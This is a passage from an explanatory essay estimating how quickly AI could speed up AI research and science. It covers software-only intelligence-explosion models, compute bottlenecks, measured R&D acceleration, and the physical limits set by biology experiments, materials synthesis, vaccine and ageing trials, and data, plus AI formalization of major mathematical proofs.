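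A three-month training run is far longer than the physical minimum, so engineers can shorten it. Cutting a 91-day run to one day would take a 91-fold gain in efficiency, or about six and a half doublings. If efficiency doubled every three months, that would take about 20 months. But labs would have to use all of those gains to shorten runs, leaving none to make the models more capable. Adding chips also shortens a run only up to a point, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the one before.

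If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. At first, people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, provided each loop multiplies capability by a constant factor. Finally, growth levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

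AI that improves AI could hit a ceiling set by the best possible algorithms or chips, or by a lack of training data, and that ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord also warns that a limited speedup could still be dangerous. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### Estimates for software alone

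Better software can run on chips a lab already has, so it doesn't require new chip factories. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how fast AI could improve through software alone. In its scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while the company's computing power stays fixed.

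The model starts from the recent past, when, by Forethought's assumption, software doubled in efficiency every three months and accounted for half of all AI progress. Three uncertain numbers then determine the outcome:

- The initial speedup in software progress from automating the research is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Forethought drew on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model.
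- The returns to research are how many times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates only while the returns are above 1.
- The distance to the limits of software is between 6 and 16 factors of ten in efficiency, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress.

With the median values, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the next takes about 3 per cent less time, compared with Solomonoff's 50 per cent. If the returns stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 11 months. Forethought avoids this by assuming that the returns fall steadily to zero as software nears its limits. They drop below 1 a sixth of the way there, after which progress slows.

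Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| at least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Compressing ten years of progress into one is a speedup of 10, the same factor the poster gives, but here it applies only to AI and lasts only a year. Forethought thinks that a speedup of 30 over a year would require either efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude or a radically new approach to AI. A variant of the model, in which labs use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, leads to much the same conclusion.

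Forethought acknowledges that these percentages depend heavily on guesses, especially about the distance to the limits. It assumes that no one pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, but it also leaves out any growth in computing power, which would add to progress. Chan and colleagues give a faster central case. They cite estimates from three areas of AI research that put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if the returns stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

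### Whether experiments need more computing power

Most AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but a lab's computing power is limited. If a useful experiment occupies 1 per cent of a lab's chips for a week, the lab can run about 5,200 a year, however clever its researchers are. More intelligent researchers make faster progress only if they learn more from each experiment or design experiments that need less computing power.

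Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research effort depends equally on computing power for experiments, C, and cognitive work, L:

research effort = (½C^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1, this expression becomes the square root of C × L. If C stays fixed while AI multiplies L, the result depends heavily on σ.

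| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the cognitive work | Effort with a million times the cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | about 250,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is below 1, fixed computing power caps the speed of research, as unavoidable waiting does in Amdahl's law. There is no such cap if the elasticity is 1 or higher. Forethought assumes it is exactly 1.

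Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee. A large increase would suggest that the companies could easily substitute computing power for employees. This approach gave σ = 2.58, which would make a software explosion plausible.

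They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. If researchers can learn what works only by testing ideas on models close to the largest size, each experiment needs more computing power as the models grow. Progress then depends on the number of such experiments rather than the total amount of computing power. This version gave σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra cognitive work would then be nearly useless without more large experiments. A software explosion would be possible only if improvements became easier to find as software advanced, and in that case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

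The data are not enough to tell which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This treats the number of large experiments as constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

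The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do it, but small experiments may reveal little about methods that matter only at the largest scale. If AI learned to extrapolate from experiments a thousand times smaller, the same chips could run a thousand times as many of them. But if the required size then kept growing with the models, research would speed up once rather than keep accelerating.

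Computing power could also run short for running the AI researchers and for training the final models, two of several such bottlenecks that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that while there are still tasks that only people can do, research capacity stays finite even with unlimited computing power. In its model, if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ between tasks is 0.5, capacity can reach 100 times what the human researchers provide alone, but only ten times if σ is close to zero.

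### How much faster AI research has become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

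The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

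Doubling the pace of AI progress probably requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training computing power as well as on methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both cognitive work and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, researchers have to do four to nine times as much cognitive work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas have also become harder to find.

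Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. If both figures are roughly right, experiments and other limits have already reduced a tenfold speedup in cognitive work to a twofold speedup in progress. But the tenfold estimate assumes that experiments are a bottleneck, so its only independent support is the staff's impressions.

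Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the doubling AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the doubling, but Tadepalli points to computing power for research. A lab has a strong incentive to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive, and counting this increase brings AI's share of the doubling below half. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times the labour alone therefore makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. On this view, further acceleration would depend heavily on how quickly labs can obtain more chips.

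The measurements cannot show whether the acceleration will continue. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ord's mathematics is a reason to be cautious about any such extrapolation, because growth over a limited period is compatible with many futures. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent could look like it is approaching a vertical asymptote, but capability would still be finite at every date if the pattern continued.

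The result also covers work with unusually quick feedback. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. AI agents can also test a change to a program and see its effect almost at once. Chan and colleagues expect that in fields such as biology, AI may have to learn from real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

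## Experiments on cells, materials and people

Molecular biologists edit DNA sequences much as programmers edit code, but the biologists usually wait days to learn what an edit does. In *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, Nahas recalls doctoral research in which preparing a modified gene to put into human cells often took weeks. Some of this waiting is due to living cells, and much of the rest is due to suppliers, couriers and working hours.

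### Ten days to test a protein

To test whether a protein designed on a computer does its job, a researcher usually starts by ordering a DNA fragment that encodes it. The researcher then clones the fragment by joining it into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, and putting the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it as the cells multiply. Once there are enough copies, the researcher checks the sequence, uses the DNA to make the protein, and measures what the protein does.

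| Step | Typical time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the DNA fragment | 6 days | the supplier's production, checks and shipping |
| Joining it into a plasmid | a few hours | enzymes |
| Growing colonies on a plate | at least 14 hours | cell growth |
| Growing one colony in liquid | about 24 hours | cell growth and working hours |
| Checking the sequence | overnight | mostly shipping and queues |
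| Making and measuring the protein | about a day | enzymes |

The six days are an average of the times that three leading suppliers advertise, according to *Rolling circle amplification of synthetic DNA accelerates biocatalytic determination of enzyme activity*. A finished plasmid takes them 14 days. The whole round takes about ten days because people start most steps during working hours, but the cells and enzymes need only about two and a half days. If everything else were instant, the round would be four times faster.

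Some of the remaining delay comes from habit. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina complains that many companies that run experiments for biologists take days to quote a price, and that finding out where a sample is can take several emails. Malina contrasts them with a company that sequences plasmids overnight for $15 each. Biologists have also replaced older multi-step cloning methods with one-step methods such as Gibson and Golden Gate assembly.

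Failed experiments add more rounds. If a cell culture doesn't grow, the cause might be the growth medium, the temperature or a mutation, and testing each one can take days. Asimov Press quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory needed six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. A more intelligent experimenter might have suspected the gasket sooner, or tested twenty possible causes in one round, so better thinking could plausibly shorten such delays a lot.

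Experiments on animals take longer. Malina estimates that a full cycle with mice takes at least two to four weeks. Human cells also divide slowly. Even the fastest take about eight hours to copy their DNA and roughly 15 more to complete the other stages before they divide.

### Faster bacteria and no bacteria

*E. coli* doubles every 20 minutes at best. A colony becomes visible when one cell has turned into roughly ten million, which takes 23 doublings, or just under eight hours at that rate. In practice it takes at least 14 hours, because the cells don't grow that fast the whole time. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, doubles in as little as 9.4 minutes and can form colonies in six hours.

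*Efficient natural plasmid transformation of Vibrio natriegens enables zero-capital molecular biology* gives clock times for the process. The researchers began at 9 am, had the cells on a plate by about 10, and could see tiny colonies by 3:30 pm. At 4:30 pm they put one colony into liquid, and by 9 the next morning they had a dense culture. The work took 24 hours, compared with about three days for *E. coli*. The culture may have been ready sooner, since nobody was there to check it for most of the last 12 hours.

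Biologists could have had this speed much earlier, and cell growth did not cause the delay. *Is faster always better?* recounts that they first isolated *V. natriegens* in 1958 but used it mainly for teaching until genetic tools for it appeared in 2016.

Making bacteria grow much faster than the fastest known species, which double every six to ten minutes, looks difficult. Cells build proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, and the proteins in each ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids. At 15 amino acids a second, a ribosome needs about eight minutes to make the proteins for another one, and bacteria built this way can't double much faster than that.

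Attempts to redesign bacteria have gained little speed so far. Nahas describes researchers who gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra starting points for copying its DNA, which cut its doubling time from 60 minutes to 56. Another team stripped a bacterium down to its essential genes, and the latest version takes twice as long to double as the one before. Researchers have identified 27 ribosomal proteins that a cell might be able to do without. Leaving them all out would save about four of the eight minutes, if the ribosome still worked.

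Making proteins is quicker without living cells. PCR, a standard laboratory method, copies DNA with enzymes and doubles the amount every minute or two. Thirty doublings make a billion copies in about an hour. *Established and Emerging Methods for Protecting Linear DNA in Cell-Free Expression Systems* reports that preparing DNA this way takes about three hours, compared with at least three days for a plasmid, a loop of DNA grown in bacteria. The researcher then adds the DNA to a cell-free mixture, which contains the protein-making machinery of broken-open cells. However, enzymes in the mixture attack DNA that has loose ends, so PCR copies produce less protein than plasmids do.

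*A rapid cell-free expression and screening platform for antibody discovery* uses this approach to test antibodies, and finishes DNA assembly and copying in under three hours. The slowest step is then ordering the DNA, which takes six of the remaining seven days. The chemistry itself is faster. A synthesis machine adds each base in a few minutes, so a strand of 200 bases takes roughly half a day, and other machines can make the rest of the gene at the same time. A laboratory that made its own DNA in a day could finish the round in two days, five times faster than the usual method.

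Even two days is far longer than the molecular processes require. A ribosome can build a protein of 300 amino acids in 20 seconds, although some proteins then take about 20 minutes to fold. With the DNA already available and a sensitive enough instrument, a test of this kind might take less than an hour. It would still take longer than five minutes for many proteins, and it would show only what the protein does in a tube.

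### Six rounds in six months

Automated laboratories remove the staffing delays. In one of the largest trials so far, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They wanted a cheaper recipe for the cell-free mixture, which contains dozens of salts, sugars and other ingredients that affect one another.

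GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each holding one reaction. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design. The robots then mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, and measured how much of a glowing test protein each reaction had made. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round. People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.

The six rounds of experiments took six months and covered 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes. Including other tests, the total was over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors.

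The reactions took up very little of the six months. Most plates needed 20 hours of warming, so six rounds took about five days. If that were the only unavoidable wait, the project could have gone about 36 times faster. Running the recipes together had already saved far more time, because testing 29,527 of them one at a time, at 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years.

The study is weaker evidence about how much the AI's thinking contributed. Before the fourth round, when results improved sharply, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each one helped. Earlier, people had to reformulate several ingredients because identical wells gave results that differed by more than 40 per cent.

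The recipe also does not work well for every protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, they could detect nine, and only six were plentiful enough to see by a standard method. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the main result covers a single protein and that the laboratory still needed experienced operators.

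### Materials and the A-Lab

Chemists often make a new ceramic by mixing powders and heating them in a furnace for hours. The heating takes this long because atoms have to move through solid grains, and the time they need rises with the square of the distance. Grinding the grains to a tenth of their size therefore makes this step about a hundred times faster. The chemists then let the sample cool and use X-rays to find out which crystals have formed.

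Robots do all of this at the A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its team reported that the lab had run for 17 days and tried to make 58 compounds that were likely to be stable according to computer calculations. Software suggested recipes based on published ones and changed them when they failed. The lab tried about 350 recipes, roughly 20 a day, and the team said it had made 41 of the compounds.

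Other chemists soon disputed this. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues concluded from the X-ray data that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements occupy the same positions at random. The calculations had predicted new compounds with those elements in regular order, and the software had not distinguished between the two. The A-Lab's leaders accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the syntheses.

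The robots' speed is undisputed, but interpreting the results was the weak step. Interpretation is cognitive work, so a better AI could improve it without a faster furnace. Until then, misinterpreted results can waste the following rounds, because the software uses each result to choose the next recipe.

Some materials tests take a long time because they measure how a material changes over time. Engineers who choose steel for a power station want to know how much it will stretch over 100,000 hours (more than 11 years) of heat and pressure. They can shorten the test by making the steel hotter or the load heavier, and then extrapolate. This works only if the steel fails in the same way under the harsher conditions, and checking that requires some long tests.

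### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists already notice that AI has sped up their desk work more than their experiments. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

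Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of the scientists surveyed named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and that the share was higher in the physical sciences and engineering. These answers are opinions rather than measurements of speed. Hall also points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

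Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

Research can speed up even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) gives the example of a group that has ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 but the group can test only ten, 90 are left over. Suppose one idea in ten is right. Before AI, the group confirmed about 0.8 a month. If it now picks ten of the 100 at random, it confirms one on average. If AI could identify the ten right ones in advance, the group would confirm all ten, more than twelve times as many as before, with only two more tests a month.

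How close AI could come to that depends on how well it can judge an idea before anyone tests it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice of which ideas to test should weigh how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not look at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspects many are worth testing.

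More laboratories would help too. According to DeepTech, a $20 million cloud laboratory at Northwestern University, funded by the US National Science Foundation, is intended to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. But the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Automation also cannot make a person's body respond sooner.

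### A vaccine designed in two days

Design can be a small part of a medical project, as it was for the COVID-19 vaccine from the American company Moderna. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to recognise the spike. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days later.

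| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch and preparing the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, until the main trial started | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, until its primary result | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Final review and emergency authorisation | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

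The whole process took 342 days, and designing the vaccine took two of them, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time. This figure understates the thinking involved, because the design relied on years of earlier research, including work on how to hold the spike of a related virus in the right shape. An AI that did such research faster would make a two-day design possible sooner.

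The project was also very fast by ordinary standards. Vaccines usually take ten years or more to develop, and the previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Moderna's 342 days were more than ten times as fast as a ten-year project. People achieved this by starting from a mature technology, spending heavily, preparing for mass production before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and shortening the gaps between stages.

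The main trial had 30,420 participants. Half received two doses of the vaccine 28 days apart and half received a placebo. 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19 at least 14 days after their second dose. The vaccine therefore prevented about 94 per cent of cases.

### What makes a trial shorter

Moderna's trial was event-driven, so its length depended on how quickly participants fell ill. The plan called for 151 cases. People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 5.65 per cent a year, so 15,000 people would produce about 848 cases in a year, and the vaccinated half would add about 50. At that rate, 151 cases would take about 61 days to appear.

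Each participant also has to wait 28 days for the second dose and 14 more for the immune response, so the count begins after 42 days. If all participants could start on the same day, the trial would take the following times.

| Participants | Days to reach 151 cases | Total length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 61 | 103 days |
| 60,000 | 31 | 73 days |
| 300,000 | 6 | 48 days |
| 3 million | less than 1 | about 43 days |

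A higher infection rate has the same effect as more participants. If infections were ten times as common, 30,000 people would be enough for a 48-day trial. Researchers could raise the rate further by infecting volunteers deliberately. In 2021, British doctors put the virus into the noses of 36 healthy, unvaccinated young adults. About half became infected, usually with detectable virus within two days. At that rate, a vaccine trial with 40 people in each group would produce about 20 infections among the unvaccinated and perhaps two among the vaccinated. The trial would take about eight weeks, including the 42 days.

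Adding volunteers would not shorten those 42 days, but using a different vaccine might. The similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech was given in two doses 21 days apart, and its trial counted cases from seven days after the second dose, for a total of 28 days. Participants showed some protection about 12 days after the first dose. So the biological minimum for this kind of vaccine may be closer to two weeks than six, but two weeks is still about 20,000 minutes.

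Moderna ran its early and main trials one after another. If each had taken only 42 days, together they would have taken 84, about a quarter of the 342 days. The rest of the time went on manufacturing, recruitment, waiting for infections, paperwork and caution. Purely administrative delays can shrink a great deal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed the final review in 18 days, compared with its usual target of about ten months.

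Other delays were less clearly administrative. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, because most serious vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks. Skipping the early trials would have saved months, but it would have meant giving an untested vaccine to tens of thousands of people at once. An AI could safely remove those trials only if it could reliably predict the side effects.

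A drug's strength matters as well. Suppose researchers compare average blood pressure between two groups. If δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the ordinary spread between individuals, a standard formula for a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference is

participants in each group ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

A trial of a drug that shifts blood pressure by half the ordinary spread needs 64 people in each group. If the drug shifts it by only a tenth of the spread, the trial needs 1,600 in each group, because the required number grows as the square of σ/δ, the spread divided by the drug's effect. Doubling the effect therefore cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. Amodei similarly argues that trials are often slow because the drugs in them barely work. Better drug design could therefore shorten testing, although it can't make blood pressure respond faster.

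Larger trials can also find rare side effects, but not ones that appear late. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about one person in 5,000. A group that size was too small to reveal the heart inflammation that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause, mostly in young men. Doctors recognised it in 2021, after millions of doses. A trial with a million people could have found it within weeks.

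The drug diethylstilbestrol (DES) had a side effect that took years to appear. Doctors gave it to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, most of whom were in their teens or early twenties by then. A one-year trial would have missed this cancer even if every pregnant woman in the world had taken part.

### Treatments that slow ageing

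Ageing combines both difficulties, since the effect is small at first and the outcome is far in the future. The death rate of adults doubles roughly every eight years of age. If a treatment halves the speed of ageing, a treated person is biologically half a year younger than an untreated one after one year, so their death rate is only about 4 per cent lower. After 16 years, their death rate is half that of an untreated person.

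A trial that compares death rates in two groups needs about 31/(ln h)² deaths, where h is the treated group's rate divided by the other group's. Detecting a halving of the death rate takes about 65 deaths, while detecting a cut of a tenth takes about 2,800. If the trial runs twice as long, the average difference between the groups is about twice as large, so it needs only a quarter as many deaths. Twice as many participants also die, so it needs only an eighth as many people.

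For participants aged about 70, with a death rate of roughly 2 per cent a year, the numbers come out as follows.

| Length of the trial | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| ten years | about 3,300 |
| five years | about 27,000 |
| one year | about 3.3 million |
| one month | about 5.8 billion |

A one-month trial would need several times as many people in their seventies as there are in the world. A one-year trial is physically possible but would be by far the largest in history, and it would show only that the treatment had begun to work. This limit is much firmer than the one on vaccines, because making the trial ten times shorter takes a thousand times as many people.

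However, the limit depends on what the treatment does. If a treatment quickly repaired existing damage and made people biologically eight years younger, it would halve their death rate. A trial with 10,000 participants would see about 150 deaths a year and could reach the necessary 65 in about five months. With 100,000 participants, it would take a little over two weeks. Nobody has such a treatment, but if an AI found one, a trial could show within months that it worked, though showing that the benefit lasted for decades would still take decades.

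Researchers can measure a treatment's effect on a whole lifespan sooner in short-lived animals. A laboratory worm lives for two or three weeks and a mouse for two or three years. But people may not respond to the treatment in the same way. Most mice die of cancer, for instance, and heart disease is a far more common cause of death in people than in mice.

### Biomarkers as a substitute for waiting

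Researchers can measure a biomarker, something in the body that changes earlier than the outcome and predicts it, instead of waiting for deaths. In the late 1990s, the FDA began to approve HIV drugs according to how far they reduced the amount of virus in the blood over about 24 weeks, rather than waiting for patients to develop AIDS or die. This worked well because the virus causes the disease, so a drug that suppresses the virus nearly always helps patients.

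A biomarker can also predict an outcome without controlling it. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs had improved the biomarker but more than doubled the death rate. Patients had been in the trial for about ten months on average, so in this case measuring deaths directly did not take long.

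For ageing, the leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which use chemical marks on a person's DNA to estimate their biological age or how fast they are ageing. The clocks predict death fairly well across large groups, but different clocks can give different results for the same treatment. In one American trial, about 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. The diet slowed the pace of ageing by 2 to 3 per cent on one clock, but had no significant effect on two clocks that estimate biological age.

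To find out which clock is reliable, researchers need to test treatments that change a clock's reading and see whether the people who take them live longer. The first such comparison takes about as long as the survival trial the clock is supposed to replace. After that, the clock could save years in testing every similar treatment. A treatment that works differently would need a new comparison, because it might change the marks on the DNA without slowing the damage that kills people.

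## Doing without experiments: reasoning, existing data and simulation

An AI would not have to wait for an experiment if it could work out the result in advance. It might reason from what people already know, find the answer in old measurements, or simulate the experiment. If this worked for practically every experiment in a century of research, most of the waiting would disappear, and the case for the five-minute limit would be much weaker.

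### What a falling apple could reveal

The best-known argument that a better reasoner needs far fewer observations is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, in a pattern aimed at the planet. People read the pattern as a string of bits (binary digits), which stops after 4,194,304 of them, or about a month and a half.

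Scientists find regularities in the bits and conclude that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional world. The next picture comes ten years later, so they have plenty of time to work out what laws such a world might have. The second picture shows that some of the objects move. The scientists have to make a major change to their theory after the third, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

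Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. The theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but it would be a serious one.

He accepts that finite data can reveal only so much. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit is very loose, since twenty bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and a message as long as the one in the story could in principle pick one out of a set whose size is a number with over a million digits.

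In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that the video would not reveal even Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen atoms. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. A webcam would show the apples falling side by side with no visible attraction, which looks like evidence against Newton. When Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 158 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

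More frames would hardly help, because the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The fall also has many possible explanations. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To make the point, titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

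### What data can decide

A rule of probability helps to separate what Yudkowsky and titotal each get right. For any two hypotheses A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The left side is how many times more probable A is than B given the data. The first ratio on the right is how many times more probable A was before the data, and the second is how much better A predicted the data than B did. If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the data do not favour either, however intelligent the reasoner is.

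For an apple that falls one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by about a nanometre, a billionth of the distance. A webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, so both theories predict the same video.

An AI could still think of both. The spaceship is a good example, because a similar thought led Einstein to general relativity, namely that a person in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. A superintelligence might well come up with the theory this way, which is close to what Yudkowsky claimed. In the stronger reading that titotal attacks, the AI would also consider the theory fairly likely. That is much harder to defend, because the AI needs data that distinguish a theory from its rivals before it can rely on that theory.

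Sometimes the necessary data already exist. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. General relativity explained the difference in 1915, and a much better reasoner might have found the theory decades sooner.

Another test of Einstein's theory required new observations. The theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers of the time could check this only during a total solar eclipse, and first succeeded in 1919. Such eclipses happen about every 18 months, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait for the next one.

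In the post, titotal acknowledges that a real AI would have far more data than a few pictures, and accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did. People still disagree about how often the data that would settle a question already exist.

### Mathematics in days

Recent results in pure mathematics show how fast AI can work when it doesn't have to wait for physical processes. One example involves Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Before a computer can check the proof, someone has to write out every step in a language such as Lean, and mathematicians expected this to take years.

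In August 2026 dozens of copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, finished formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, or one for every 32 seconds of the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the morning of the fifth day the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, but they completed it that evening.

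A much longer proof followed in October. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and roughly 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. Along the way, they found and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published record.

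Both projects started from proofs that people had already found, but AI has also found new proofs quickly. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The system used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

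The ratio of 90 years to 88 hours, about 9,000, is not a fair estimate of the speedup in mathematics, because the system could build on 90 years of other people's work and other famous problems remained open. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof of this conjecture about prime numbers took months of expert-guided work with Claude. Checking the proof was much quicker. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that machine checks of the proof's 17 million lines of code finished the day after its release.

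Even 88 hours is more than 1,000 times as long as five minutes. But computation and coordination take up that time, and both can get faster. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

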